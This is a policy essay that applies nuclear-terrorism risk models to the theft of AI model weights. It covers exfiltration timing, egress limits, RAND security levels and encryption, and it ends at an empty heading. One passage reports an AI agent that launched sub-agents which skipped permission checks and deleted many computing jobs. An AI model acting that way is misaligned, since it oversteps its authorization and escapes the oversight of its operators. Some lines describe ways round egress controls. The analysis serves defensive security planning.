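*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) splits a terrorist nuclear attack into stages and multiplies the chances of getting through each one. The model starts with N groups that want to carry out such an attack and might succeed. Each has a probability Pa of making a serious attempt in a given year to get a weapon or the material for one. Bunn's example has two groups and a Pa of 0.3, so the expected number of attempts is A = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 a year.

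A group can try to get the material in four ways, each with its own chance of success.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with an insider's help | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

One attempt in five therefore succeeds. The group then has a probability Pw of making a weapon that works, which includes moving the material to wherever it will do the work. Bunn sets this at 0.4. Finally there is a probability Pd, set at 0.7, that the group decides to use the weapon, gets it to the target and sets it off. The chance that a given attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is

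Ps = 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056.

(The printed article has 0.5 instead of 0.05 for the state route in this line, which would make the answer 0.081. Its total of 0.056 is right. The annual formula has a similar slip, with 0.056 where 0.944 belongs.)

With 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − 0.944^0.6, or about 3.4 percent. Over ten years it is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or 29 percent.

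Bunn puts the damage from one attack, C, at $4 trillion. That covers the immediate destruction and part of the economic and political aftermath around the world. The expected loss from a theft that has already succeeded is

E(L) = Pw × Pd × C = 0.4 × 0.7 × $4 trillion = $1.12 trillion.

This is also what it would be worth to prevent the theft.

### Taking weaponization out

If the stolen material were ready to use, Pw would be 1 and the expected loss from a theft would be 1 × 0.7 × $4 trillion = $2.8 trillion, 2.5 times as much. The damage and the chance of delivery don't affect this ratio because they are the same in both calculations.

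The chance that an attempt ends in an attack also rises 2.5 times, to 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.14. With 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade, the ten-year chance of at least one attack becomes 1 − 0.86^6, or about 60 percent. That is only about twice the original 29 percent, because a decade with two attacks counts the same as a decade with one. The expected number of attacks in a decade does rise 2.5 times, from 0.34 to 0.84.

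Without the weaponization step, the ten-year chance would stay at 29 percent only if each attempt still had a 5.6 percent chance of ending in an attack. Acquisition could then succeed only 8 percent of the time (0.056 / 0.7 = 0.08), compared with 20 percent in Bunn's example, so guards, police and border officials would have to stop 92 percent of attempts instead of 80 percent.

Bunn also calculates the effect of better security, assuming that it halves the success rate of both kinds of theft, cuts black-market success by 40 percent, and discourages groups enough that they make 20 percent fewer attempts. The ten-year chance of an attack falls from 29 to 14 percent. If weaponization were no obstacle, the same improvements would leave the chance at 32 percent, slightly above the original 29, so they would roughly offset the loss of that step.

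The 0.4 chance of making a workable bomb has no firm basis, and Bunn presents it as one plausible estimate among others. *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it* (Bunn, 2020) sets out a pessimistic and an optimistic version of the same model. The pessimistic version keeps the 0.4 and gives a 27 percent chance of an attack in ten years. The optimistic version assumes a single group that makes one attempt a decade on average, with a 0.2 chance of making the bomb and a 0.4 chance of delivering it, which gives a ten-year chance of 0.78 percent. Without the bomb-making step, that chance would be 3.9 percent, five times as high.

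### Mueller's twenty obstacles

John Mueller's figures give a far larger multiplier. In his 2010 essay *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he gives the terrorists an even chance at each of 20 obstacles, which he considers heavily biased in their favor. Their chance of overcoming all 20 is then one in 1,048,576. With a one-in-three chance at each obstacle, which Mueller thinks somewhat more realistic, it falls to one in about 3.5 billion.

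Sorting the obstacles by stage takes some judgment, but roughly five concern getting the material. About ten concern moving it and building the bomb, including crossing borders, equipping a machine shop, recruiting skilled people who stay loyal, working from precise blueprints and keeping everything secret for months. The other five concern getting a device that weighs a ton or more to its target and setting it off. Bunn's Pw covers the same steps as the middle ten.

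If an attempt has even odds of passing each obstacle, removing one obstacle doubles its chance of success, and removing ten multiplies it by 1,024. An attempt would then succeed about one time in a thousand. The multiplier depends heavily on how many obstacles are removed, since removing eight would give 256 and removing twelve would give 4,096.

The next table uses Bunn's $4 trillion in every row, though Mueller would probably choose a lower figure. The table starts from a successful theft, so it leaves out the five obstacles to getting the material.

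| Source of the chances | Expected loss from a theft | Without weaponization | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunn's 2006 example | $1.12 trillion | $2.8 trillion | 2.5 |
| Bunn's optimistic 2020 example | $320 billion | $1.6 trillion | 5 |
| Mueller, even odds | $122 million | $125 billion | 1,024 |
| Mueller, one in three | $279,000 | $16.5 billion | About 59,000 |

The view that implies a larger multiplier also implies a smaller expected loss. Someone who agrees with Bunn and Wier that making a bomb is "not as difficult as many believe" once the material is in hand should think that removing that obstacle would only modestly increase a risk that was already enormous. Someone who agrees with Mueller should think that the difficulty of weaponization provides most of our protection, and that a comparable theft without that step would be much more alarming, though still less alarming than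 on Bunn and Wier's view.

Mueller argues that some risks are too small to worry about even when the consequences are catastrophic, and suggests that one in a million per attempt might be small enough. The essay quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found a yearly chance of one in 100,000 "not the most comforting". At Bunn's rate of 0.6 attempts a year, Mueller's even odds at each step give a yearly chance of about one in 1.7 million, well below Sunstein's figure. Without the ten weaponization steps, it would be about one in 1,700, almost 60 times Sunstein's figure. So even someone who accepts this argument about nuclear terrorism can't apply it to something equally destructive that works as soon as it is stolen.

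### Multiplying by even odds

Multiplying the probabilities along a chain is valid if each one is the chance of passing that step for a group that has passed all the earlier ones. Mueller's even odds don't account for what we would learn about the group from its earlier successes. A gang that has corrupted the right insiders, got real uranium out and smuggled it across two borders is probably much more capable than the average gang that tries to.

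A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of all groups are competent and pass each step 90 percent of the time, while the other half pass only 10 percent of the time. The average chance of passing the first step is 50 percent, as Mueller assumes. But a randomly chosen group has about a 6 percent chance of passing all 20 steps, rather than one in a million, because nearly every group that passes the early steps is competent. Removing ten steps raises that chance to about 17 percent, so the multiplier is less than 3 instead of 1,024.

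The split is arbitrary, and real groups may all be equally bad at this. Still, multiplying even odds across many steps can give a tiny probability of success, and so an enormous multiplier, without evidence that any one step is hard. That calculation alone doesn't make a multiplier in the thousands credible.

Success at one step can also make success at another more likely because an attacker plans for both. Bunn warns that security failures are not independent, since a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, can plan to defeat a main system and its backup together. This dependence affects Bunn's model less than Mueller's because Bunn's has only three stages, but it still matters. A group clever enough to steal the material is likely to be better than average at building the bomb, so Pw could be higher for actual thieves than for terrorist groups in general.

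### Can history choose between the estimates?

Graham Allison made the longest-running public bet on the question. He reports in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2018) that he staked $51 against colleagues' $49 that terrorists would carry out a nuclear attack by the end of 2014, and lost. He then put the odds of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher, but none occurred.

Allison compared the first decade to one toss of a slightly weighted coin, from which we can learn very little, and noted that two tails in a row would still come up about a quarter of the time. He is right, but this is a weak defense of the forecast. Bunn's 2006 values fit the record better, because they give a 50 percent chance of twenty years without an attack. Mueller's values give almost 100 percent. The twenty years without an attack since Bunn's article therefore favor Mueller over Bunn by only two to one, which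 is far too little to decide between a multiplier of 2.5 and one of a thousand. Even a long record without attacks wouldn't show whether thieves fail to build a weapon or never get the material, because it tests all the steps together.

In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) argue that nobody should put numbers on the risk of nuclear terrorism. They call it a "virtual risk", meaning that there is so little relevant experience that even the best analyst's estimate is speculation. As evidence, they cite published estimates of the yearly chance, which differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion to more than one in two. This slightly overstates the disagreement, because the higher figure, Allison's, was for a decade and the lower one, Mueller's, was for a single attempt. But if there were six attempts a decade, the two would still differ by a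 factor of almost 300 million.

Their other objections are to the method, which engineers developed for large technical systems. Its formal use began with studies of reactor safety in the 1970s, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Terrorists can change their plans in response to security measures, so their chance of failure is harder to measure than a pump's. For example, metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but Downes and Hobbs cite research finding that terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination instead, with a similar loss of life. The model also requires its user to enter the chance that a group will attempt a theft or choose the black market, though these are the decisions an analyst would most like to predict.

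Bunn concedes much of this. He expects groups to make more attempts when they think they are likely to succeed, but his model doesn't calculate how many more, so he had to assume the 20 percent drop in attempts under better security. The calculation without weaponization leaves attempts at 0.6 a year, which is probably too low, because removing that step would make the whole plan more attractive. If attempts doubled to 1.2 a year, the ten-year chance of an attack would be 84 percent instead of 60 percent. Groups that had no hope of building a bomb might also join in. The factor of 2.5 therefore underestimates the full effect, even if 0.4 is exactly right.

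Downes and Hobbs still consider such models useful for organizing an argument and finding where people disagree. The calculation works well for that purpose because it shows that the value of the missing step depends almost entirely on Pw, and that better estimates of the damage or of delivery would not help determine it.

### From uranium to weights

Applying the 2.5 figure to a theft of model weights means treating the weights as fissile material that needs no work. This approach has several problems.

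The most obvious difference is the damage. Bunn's $4 trillion figure has no connection to the misuse of an AI model. If a thief had the same 70 percent chance of carrying out an attack with the weights, the attack would have to do $1.6 trillion of damage for the expected damage to match the $1.12 trillion from Bunn's theft of fissile material (0.7 × $1.6 trillion). Below that figure, stealing the weights has the lower expected damage, despite the missing step. For example, a 70 percent chance of a $10 billion cyberattack is an expected loss of $7 billion, 1/160 of Bunn's.

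Bunn's equation also assumes that the stolen goods are used once, but a thief can use a model repeatedly. The expected loss then becomes n × q × D, where n is the number of attempts, q is the chance that each succeeds and D is the average damage. It would take 160 attempts at the $10 billion attack to match the nuclear figure. That would seem like a lot for a human gang, but more feasible for a few dozen agents working around the clock. The attempts wouldn't be independent, though, because victims would repair the weakness that the first attacks revealed. Later attacks would succeed less often or do less harm, unless the thief struck many targets at the same time.

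The chance of getting stolen weights into use is also below 1, because the thief still needs the architecture, the hardware and someone able to make them work together. If this chance is u, the multiplier is u / Pw. For a competent team, u might be 0.9, which reduces the multiplier from 2.5 to 2.25. For an amateur group, it might be 0.5, which reduces the multiplier to 1.25. Both values of u are guesses, since there is no public case of such a theft to estimate them from.

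The last stage also needs a new estimate, because Bunn's 0.7 is the chance of delivering and detonating a finished bomb, while a weights thief's remaining steps depend on the intended harm. For a biological weapon, laboratory work may take the place of weaponization. If a group had a 40 percent chance of completing that work, the expected loss would still be multiplied by 0.4, and the weights thief's advantage over the uranium thief would disappear.

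A group without fissile material can't cause a nuclear explosion, so the whole expected loss can be attributed to the theft. Stealing AI weights adds only the expected damage beyond what the thief could do with a free model. If a thief could expect to do $5 billion of damage with a free model and $7 billion with the stolen one, the theft accounts for $2 billion.

Given these corrections, multiplying the nuclear expected loss by 2.5 does not give the expected loss from the theft of a model's weights. The corrections don't make weaponization any less valuable as a barrier in the nuclear case.

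### States, criminals and terrorists

Bunn's equations allow each group to have its own probabilities, but the worked example uses the same ones for both groups. Downes and Hobbs object to treating terrorist groups as interchangeable. They contrast Aum Shinrikyo, which operated mainly in a rich country with capable police, with al-Qaeda, which moved between countries and at times had a state's support. The differences are even larger if we include thieves who aren't terrorists.

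They also affect what an average means. A Pw of 0.4 could mean that every group has a 40 percent chance of success, or that two in five groups are certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail. The overall multiplier from removing the weaponization step is 2.5 in both cases, but in the second, the whole increase comes from groups that would otherwise have failed.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. The terrorists' chances of making a bomb are Bunn's, and the rest are guesses.

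| Thief | Turning fissile material into a weapon | Getting stolen weights into use | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced state | Mostly a delay (0.9) | Nearly certain, with its own data centers (close to 1) | About 1.1 |
| Criminal group | Would probably sell the material, and must find a buyer | Can use the model directly on one or two rented servers, if it has the engineers | Very large, but for smaller harms |
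| Terrorist group | Difficult (0.2 to 0.4) | Depends on finding an engineer (0.5 to 0.9) | 1.25 to 4.5 |

Weaponization rarely stops an advanced state, so removing that step barely changes the chance that the state ends up with something usable. The more important difference is that governments have mostly kept nuclear weapons to deter others, not to use them in attacks. In Issues in Science and Technology, Mueller quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's view that Iran would find such weapons "too precious to waste killing people". Bunn's 0.7 for delivery and detonation would be far too high for most states. A government has no such reason to leave a stolen model unused, and could use it for spying or hacking every day.

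Criminal groups gain the most when the stolen item is model weights instead of fissile material. Thieves have taken weapons-usable uranium and plutonium many times, apparently to sell it, and by 2005 the IAEA had recorded eighteen seizures that the countries concerned confirmed. According to Bunn, none of the known cases seems to have involved a real buyer or come close to a sale. Thieves who had buyers may never have been caught. Buyers and sellers each have to worry that the other is a swindler, a killer or a government agent. Criminals with stolen weights don't have to find a terrorist before the theft becomes dangerous. They can use the model themselves for fraud or extortion, or sell copies and keep the original. Each crime would usually do far less harm than a nuclear explosion, and an ordinary gang could do much of that harm with a free model.

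For a terrorist group, the increase depends mostly on its members' skills. A small group can afford a server, but without an engineer it may never get an unfamiliar model to run properly. The low end of the range in the table is for a group that might well have built the bomb but has only even odds of running the model. The high end is for a group with good software engineers but nobody who can machine uranium, which is probably the more common case.

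## How does defense in depth change when a thief can act at once?

Defenses against nuclear terrorism continue after a theft. Police can recover the material, border officers can intercept it, and intelligence agencies can look for the people building the bomb. They have time because building a bomb is difficult. A developer whose model weights are stolen has far fewer options, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, and a competent thief may have the model running within days or weeks. The developer therefore has to keep thieves away from the weights or catch them while they are still copying the files.

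Press reports in December 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic can do this against criminals but not against a highly capable government.

### The nuclear layers in order

Owners of fissile material guard it with fences, vaults, alarms and armed staff, and track it by weighing, sealing and recording it. Bunn and Wier found that in 2006 the world's stocks were in hundreds of buildings in more than 40 countries, under security arrangements "ranging from excellent to appalling". Each of 128 research reactors or associated sites held at least 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Thieves can choose the worst-protected site, so strong security in most places doesn't make up for weak security in a few.

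Accounting also helps the owner notice a loss. Once the owner raises the alarm, police and soldiers can search for the material, and radiation detectors at ports and border crossings may pick it up. If the thieves still get it to a workshop, police and intelligence agencies can look for unusual purchases, approaches to specialists, and gang members willing to talk.

Scientists can also trace seized material, or the debris from an explosion, by comparing its composition with samples from known producers. Tracing debris comes too late to stop the attack, but it may reveal which site needs better guards. The possibility of being traced also gives governments a reason not to arm terrorists. Bunn and Wier think a state is unlikely to hand over material deliberately, because it would face retaliation if someone traced the attack back to it.

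### How soon must someone notice a loss?

An alarm helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Defenders can count on stopping the thieves only if building a bomb takes longer than the longest time a loss can go unnoticed plus the time police need to find the material. If the owner checks the stock every month and the thieves need six months to build the bomb, the police have at least five months to search. If the thieves have made every other part of the bomb in advance and need only two weeks, the owner may not discover the theft until after they have finished.

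The IAEA applies the same reasoning to states and calls it timely detection. How soon inspectors should be able to discover that a state has diverted material depends roughly on how long the state would need to convert it into weapon parts. The goal is one month for highly enriched uranium or plutonium outside irradiated fuel, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for less enriched uranium. But a fully prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, so inspectors who took a month to detect the diversion would depend on the state needing a few more weeks for everything else.

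Accounting can also miss a loss. A plant can simply count sealed containers, but it has to measure powders and liquids, and every measurement has an error. A plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a 1 percent error couldn't confidently account for 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. An insider who took a little at a time could stay within that margin. This may be one reason the owners of seized material had so rarely noticed it was missing.

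### Can several weak layers stop a plot?

Michael Levi, a physicist and security analyst, argued in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) that imperfect defenses can together stop a plot, because the group must get past all of them and the defenders need to succeed only once. This applies even to defenses that people often dismiss because a clever group could get past them. Levi thought that analysts worried too much about an opponent who never makes a mistake. Real groups make mistakes, and a long plot gives them many chances to do so.

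Suppose a plot has to get past guards, checks on staff and stock, a search for the missing material, border controls, and police work against the builders. If each has only a 30 percent chance of stopping the plot, its chance of getting past all five is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent.

Levi also stressed that the layers can strengthen each other. For example, a group that avoids a port because of its detectors may have to hire more smugglers and spend longer on the road, which gives the police more people to catch or turn into informers. A group that fears failure may choose another kind of attack, even if the nuclear plot has a reasonable chance of working.

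Bunn and Wier doubt that border controls would stop smuggled nuclear material. Highly enriched uranium gives off so little radiation that workers handle the metal with their hands and smuggling it is "extremely difficult to detect". Sixty kilograms, about what the Hiroshima bomb contained, would fit in a one-gallon container. Plutonium is easier to detect.

These doubts weaken Levi's case only modestly. If border controls stopped 5 percent of plots instead of 30, the plot's chance of success in the example would rise from 17 to 23 percent, because the other layers would still stop most plots. In 2006, for instance, a smuggler got about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium past border officers from Russia into Georgia, but the police caught him because his buyer was an undercover agent.

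A more serious problem is that the example treats the layers as independent, as Mueller does with his even odds. Levi's argument also depends on the plot being long, because the search, the border checks and the police each have a chance to stop the thieves only while they still have a lot to do.

### When guards get no second chance

The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, has to plan for intruders who don't intend to leave. At some buildings, if they reached the right material, they might be able to build and detonate a crude device on the spot. Guards waiting to catch them on the way out, border controls and police searches would be useless against them.

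In 1994 the department therefore ruled that any site where this might be possible had to keep intruders from reaching the material. Guards could not rely on catching them on the way out, as they might with ordinary thieves.

The planning still depends on time, but on minutes instead of months. After an alarm sounds, the remaining walls and locks must delay the intruders for longer than the guards take to arrive. If the guards are ten minutes away, an alarm on a vault door that holds for five minutes sounds too late. The site's operators can put the alarm further out, add barriers, station guards closer, or get rid of the material.

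### How far do weights resemble that case?

Stolen weights resemble a bomb assembled on site in that catching the thief after they have a complete copy doesn't undo the theft. But most of the differences between the two cases favor the defender.

A bomb assembled inside the building could go off within minutes, but someone who steals model weights still has to get the model running and then carry out an attack. A developer that notices the theft can use that time to help likely victims prepare.

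An intrusion to steal weights also tends to last longer. Armed intruders at a nuclear site have to be faster than the guards, while hackers try to stay hidden and may spend months inside a network before they reach what they want. Copying very large files then takes more time. Catching thieves on their way out was inadequate for the most dangerous nuclear sites, but it is still very valuable for protecting weights. Defenders have until the copying ends, because a thief with only half the files has a model with large parts missing, which probably won't work.

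The closest equivalent to a bomb assembled on site is an intruder who uses the model on the developer's machines or through someone else's account. No files have to leave, so controls on copying files out don't help. But the developer can cut off access as soon as it notices the intrusion.

### The same layers for weights

| Layer | Fissile material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding and accounting | Guards, vaults and regular measurement | Limits on access, and logs of who reads the files |
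| Detecting a loss | Some of the stock is missing | Unusual access or traffic, since the original is still there |
| Recovery | Police can take the material back | Police can seize a copy but can't show that it was the only one |
| Border detection | Radiation detectors and customs searches | Files cross borders over the internet, so the nearest equivalent is the edge of the developer's network |
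| Police and intelligence work | Months or years to find a group that needs specialists and a workshop | Possibly only days, to find engineers renting ordinary servers |
| Tracing the source | The material's composition points to its producer | The model's answers may identify the developer, but not the thief |

Stealing model weights can leave the original in place, so owners who see no sign of a theft may wrongly conclude that none occurred. The Washington Times (2024) reported an account from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that studied AI security for the US State Department. In his account, a security official at a leading AI lab told an employee not to worry about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The lack of a known Chinese equivalent is weak evidence against theft, because a government that stole a model for hacking or intelligence would have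 good reason to keep it out of public rankings.

A more recent incident at Anthropic shows how a company can overlook activity on its own machines. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page document, describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The company found out only because the jobs disappeared, and copying a file wouldn't have caused a disruption like that.

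Police work remains more useful against thieves who try to sell stolen weights than against those who keep them for private use. A seller has to find buyers and may approach an undercover agent, as the uranium smuggler in Georgia did. But the police would have to catch the seller before the first sale.

### What helps after the files have gone

The developer can warn governments and the organizations a thief would probably attack. It also still has the model, so it can look for the same software flaws the thief will find and get them fixed. Anthropic started this kind of work without waiting for a theft. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, and gave participants limited access to Mythos Preview.

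Some weaknesses take much longer to repair. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Eight large technology companies urged everyone to adopt newer encryption sooner. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) adds that US authorities didn't consider the threat immediate or widespread. But some governments already store encrypted messages they hope to read one day. If one of them stole a model that could make the same discoveries, newer encryption would protect future messages but not those already stored.

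Warning and repair are also less useful against slower or less predictable harms. A developer can't tell a rival army which weapon to expect, and a health ministry can't prepare for every possible disease. Both measures work best for cyberattacks, where defenders at least know which software they use.

The fear of being traced is a weaker deterrent for someone stealing model weights than for a state thinking of supplying a nuclear bomb. A developer might recognize its stolen model from distinctive answers, but every copy gives the same answers, so investigators would have to identify the thief from traces of the break-in. Even if they blamed a particular government, it would probably deny the charge and face sanctions or criminal indictments, since governments rarely treat espionage as an act of war.

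### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, people without permission got access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them send requests to several models, including Mythos Preview. *Closing the AI Security Gap* appears to describe the same incident and says that an unauthorized group reached the model on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing.

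The key gave them access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It reported that nobody had accessed the weights or customer data.

Detection was slow, although the response took only 90 minutes. The delay was tolerable because the intruders could only use the model, and Anthropic could revoke their access. If they had spent the two weeks copying weights, the quick response would have achieved very little. Even a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry about 1,500 GB in two weeks, which is more than the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

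A developer that hosts a model can also search past transcripts for misuse, which it can't do when a thief runs a stolen copy. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic accidentally left its biological safety filters off for the contractors who rate its models' answers. During that time, about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models. When Anthropic discovered the error, it searched the transcripts it had kept. Apart from authorized safety tests, the search flagged 62 exchanges, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

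### Moving effort to before the theft

In the earlier example, five layers that each stopped 30 percent of plots left the plotters a 17 percent chance of success. Suppose that, for weights, the search, the border and the police each stop only 5 percent. The thief's chance rises to 0.7^2 × 0.95^3, or about 42 percent. To bring it back to 17 percent, each of the two layers before the theft would have to stop 56 percent of attempts instead of 30. As in the calculation with Bunn's figures, nearly all the extra protection has to come from preventing the theft, unless developers can build new obstacles into the weights or the chips.

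RAND expected the large size of weight files to make unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "egress bandwidth controls," which limit how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the company's weights. These limits are meant to make a large copy slow and conspicuous enough for the company to block it.

The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection.

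| Speed of outgoing data | 1,000 GB of weights | 5,000 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 46 days |

The time needed to copy the weights gives the developer a chance to respond, as the time needed to build a weapon does in the nuclear case. The developer has to notice the copying and stop it before the last files leave. For the smaller model, if staff took a day to investigate an alarm, they would be too late in the top three rows but would still have more than a week in the bottom row.

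A developer can't set the limit on outgoing data at zero, because customers need their answers, but those answers are small. A token is about four bytes, so a busy server with eight chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, sends out only about half a megabit a second. At that limit, copying 1,000 GB through one server would take about six months. But a thief who controlled 100 such servers could copy a different part of the file through each and finish in less than two days. The developer therefore has to watch the total leaving all the servers as well as the amount leaving each one. A thief could also shrink the weights before copying them, with some loss of accuracy.

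None of this stops someone from walking out with a copy, since a disk that fits in a pocket can hold several terabytes. Anthropic also requires two people to authorize access to the weights and lets only approved software run on certain machines, two of the more than 100 controls it lists. RAND favors interfaces that make copying difficult. Most people and programs that use a model need only its answers, so they shouldn't be able to read the full weights.

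### RAND's five levels

RAND based its security levels on interviews with 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker, which RAND describes by the people, time and money it has for a single operation.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
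| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best state hackers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

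RAND claims less for SL5 than for the other levels. It says a system at SL4 can "likely" stop the attacks listed for that level, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5. An SL4 attacker's $10 million budget is a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model, so a government that is confident of success can save a great deal by stealing one.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

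Faisal reports that Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says only that RAND wrote the standards, so it isn't clear from the coverage who made every assessment. Reuters couldn't verify the Financial Times report.

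Anthropic's objection matters for the exact rating because an outsider can't see every control, and some of Anthropic's may be better than its overall level suggests. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that allowing only approved software to run is an SL4 measure. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are also a step toward SL4, although Anthropic enforces them in its network and RAND wants them enforced in hardware.

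But the objection does little to rebut the main finding, because Anthropic has said much the same. In its August risk report, the company said its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who use previously unknown flaws. It added that no leading developer could stop such attackers yet.

Anthropic used to give a different reason for excluding state attackers from its security standard. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes a passage from the company's policy, which said that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make these attackers much more dangerous. That was easier to believe before models could break into well-protected networks by themselves. The post also argues that Anthropic probably doesn't meet even its narrower standard, because employees of the cloud companies it relies on might be able to access its models.

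Hackers with far fewer resources than a state have also had some success. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) reported a break-in by researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. Breaking into a company is often the first step toward reaching its weights, though it doesn't guarantee access to them.

### What would it take to reach SL4?

Rosen told the Financial Times that companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow their work on new models. A company that adopted them alone might fall behind its competitors, which is a good argument for requiring them of every company. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Anthropic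 has moved some way in this direction. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry.

Protecting model weights will probably get harder over time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* predicts that new data centers will give attackers more ways in, and that AI will improve attackers' skills faster than defenses mature. It also predicts that other protections will make stealing weights more attractive. As companies check customers more carefully and make it harder to train imitations on a model's answers, people who want an unrestricted model have fewer alternatives to theft. Levi's layers could strengthen each other because the plotters had to pass all of them, whereas better protection on one route to an unrestricted model can push attackers toward another.

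*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes first securing the most dangerous models that companies use internally, including versions without safeguards and versions trained to be as capable as possible at hacking or biology. It recommends at least roughly SL4 protection for these models. This resembles nuclear security, where sites with enough material for a bomb need much stronger protection than sites with a small sample.

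It should also cost less than raising everything to SL4 at once. RAND points out that models for customers are hard to isolate because they have to be online. A version that only a few researchers use doesn't have to be, so a company could keep it on a separate network. This would be somewhat less convenient for the researchers, and the company would have to resist copying the model elsewhere whenever a project was running late.

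## Can an obstacle be put in the way of a thief who already has the weights?

Stolen model weights have no built-in obstacle like the work of turning fissile material into a weapon, so developers or governments have to create one. They could encrypt the weights so that only protected hardware can read them, make the model run only on certain chips, restrict the computing power a thief can get, or fix the weaknesses a thief would use the model to attack.

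Encryption is the most effective of the four approaches, because a thief who copies an encrypted file and never gets the key cannot use it. But the developer has to decrypt the model to run it, and the most capable thieves will try to steal the key or the decrypted copy. As of 2026, the other three approaches would not stop most thieves from using the stolen weights.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

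Nuclear weapons designers had to plan for the theft of a finished weapon, since the thief would not be slowed down by having to build one. Many US weapons therefore carry permissive action links, electronic locks meant to prevent detonation until someone enters an authorized code. Bunn and Wier say the modern versions are integral to the weapon and very difficult to bypass. They also permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to tamper with the lock.

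Because of the limit on wrong codes, even a short code gives good protection. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, and a thief who entered one every ten seconds could try them all in 116 days. But if the weapon disables itself after ten wrong codes, the thief has one chance in 100,000 of guessing correctly.

Many weapons also have safety devices that prevent detonation until the weapon has gone through its expected flight. An artillery shell, for example, might have to register the acceleration of firing and then a period of free flight.

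Older weapons may lack modern locks, though Bunn and Wier thought that Russia and the United States had probably destroyed most of those without them. A lock also leaves the fissile material intact. Thieves who couldn't set off a stolen weapon might remove the material and try to make a crude bomb, though they would then have to do the weaponization themselves. Some modern designs contain too little material for a crude bomb, but a thermonuclear weapon would probably provide enough.

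### Why a file needs a different kind of lock

A limit on wrong passwords doesn't work for a copied file. If a program attached to the weights erased them after ten wrong passwords, the thief could restore a saved copy and keep guessing. Trying different passwords on 100 copies at once would cut the 116 days to just over one day.

A file has no sensors, so any program that checks where it is running has to rely on information from the computer, which the thief controls. The developer could train the model to work only after it receives a password, but that would be another trained refusal, and thieves can remove those cheaply.

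Encryption doesn't need to limit the number of guesses, because there are too many possible keys to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every one would take about ten billion billion years.

An encrypted file is safer than a locked weapon in one respect, because a thief can't salvage anything from it without the key. A developer that learns of the theft can also encrypt its own copy with a new key and destroy every copy of the old key. The stolen file is then permanently useless unless the thief already has the old key.

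### Encrypting the weights

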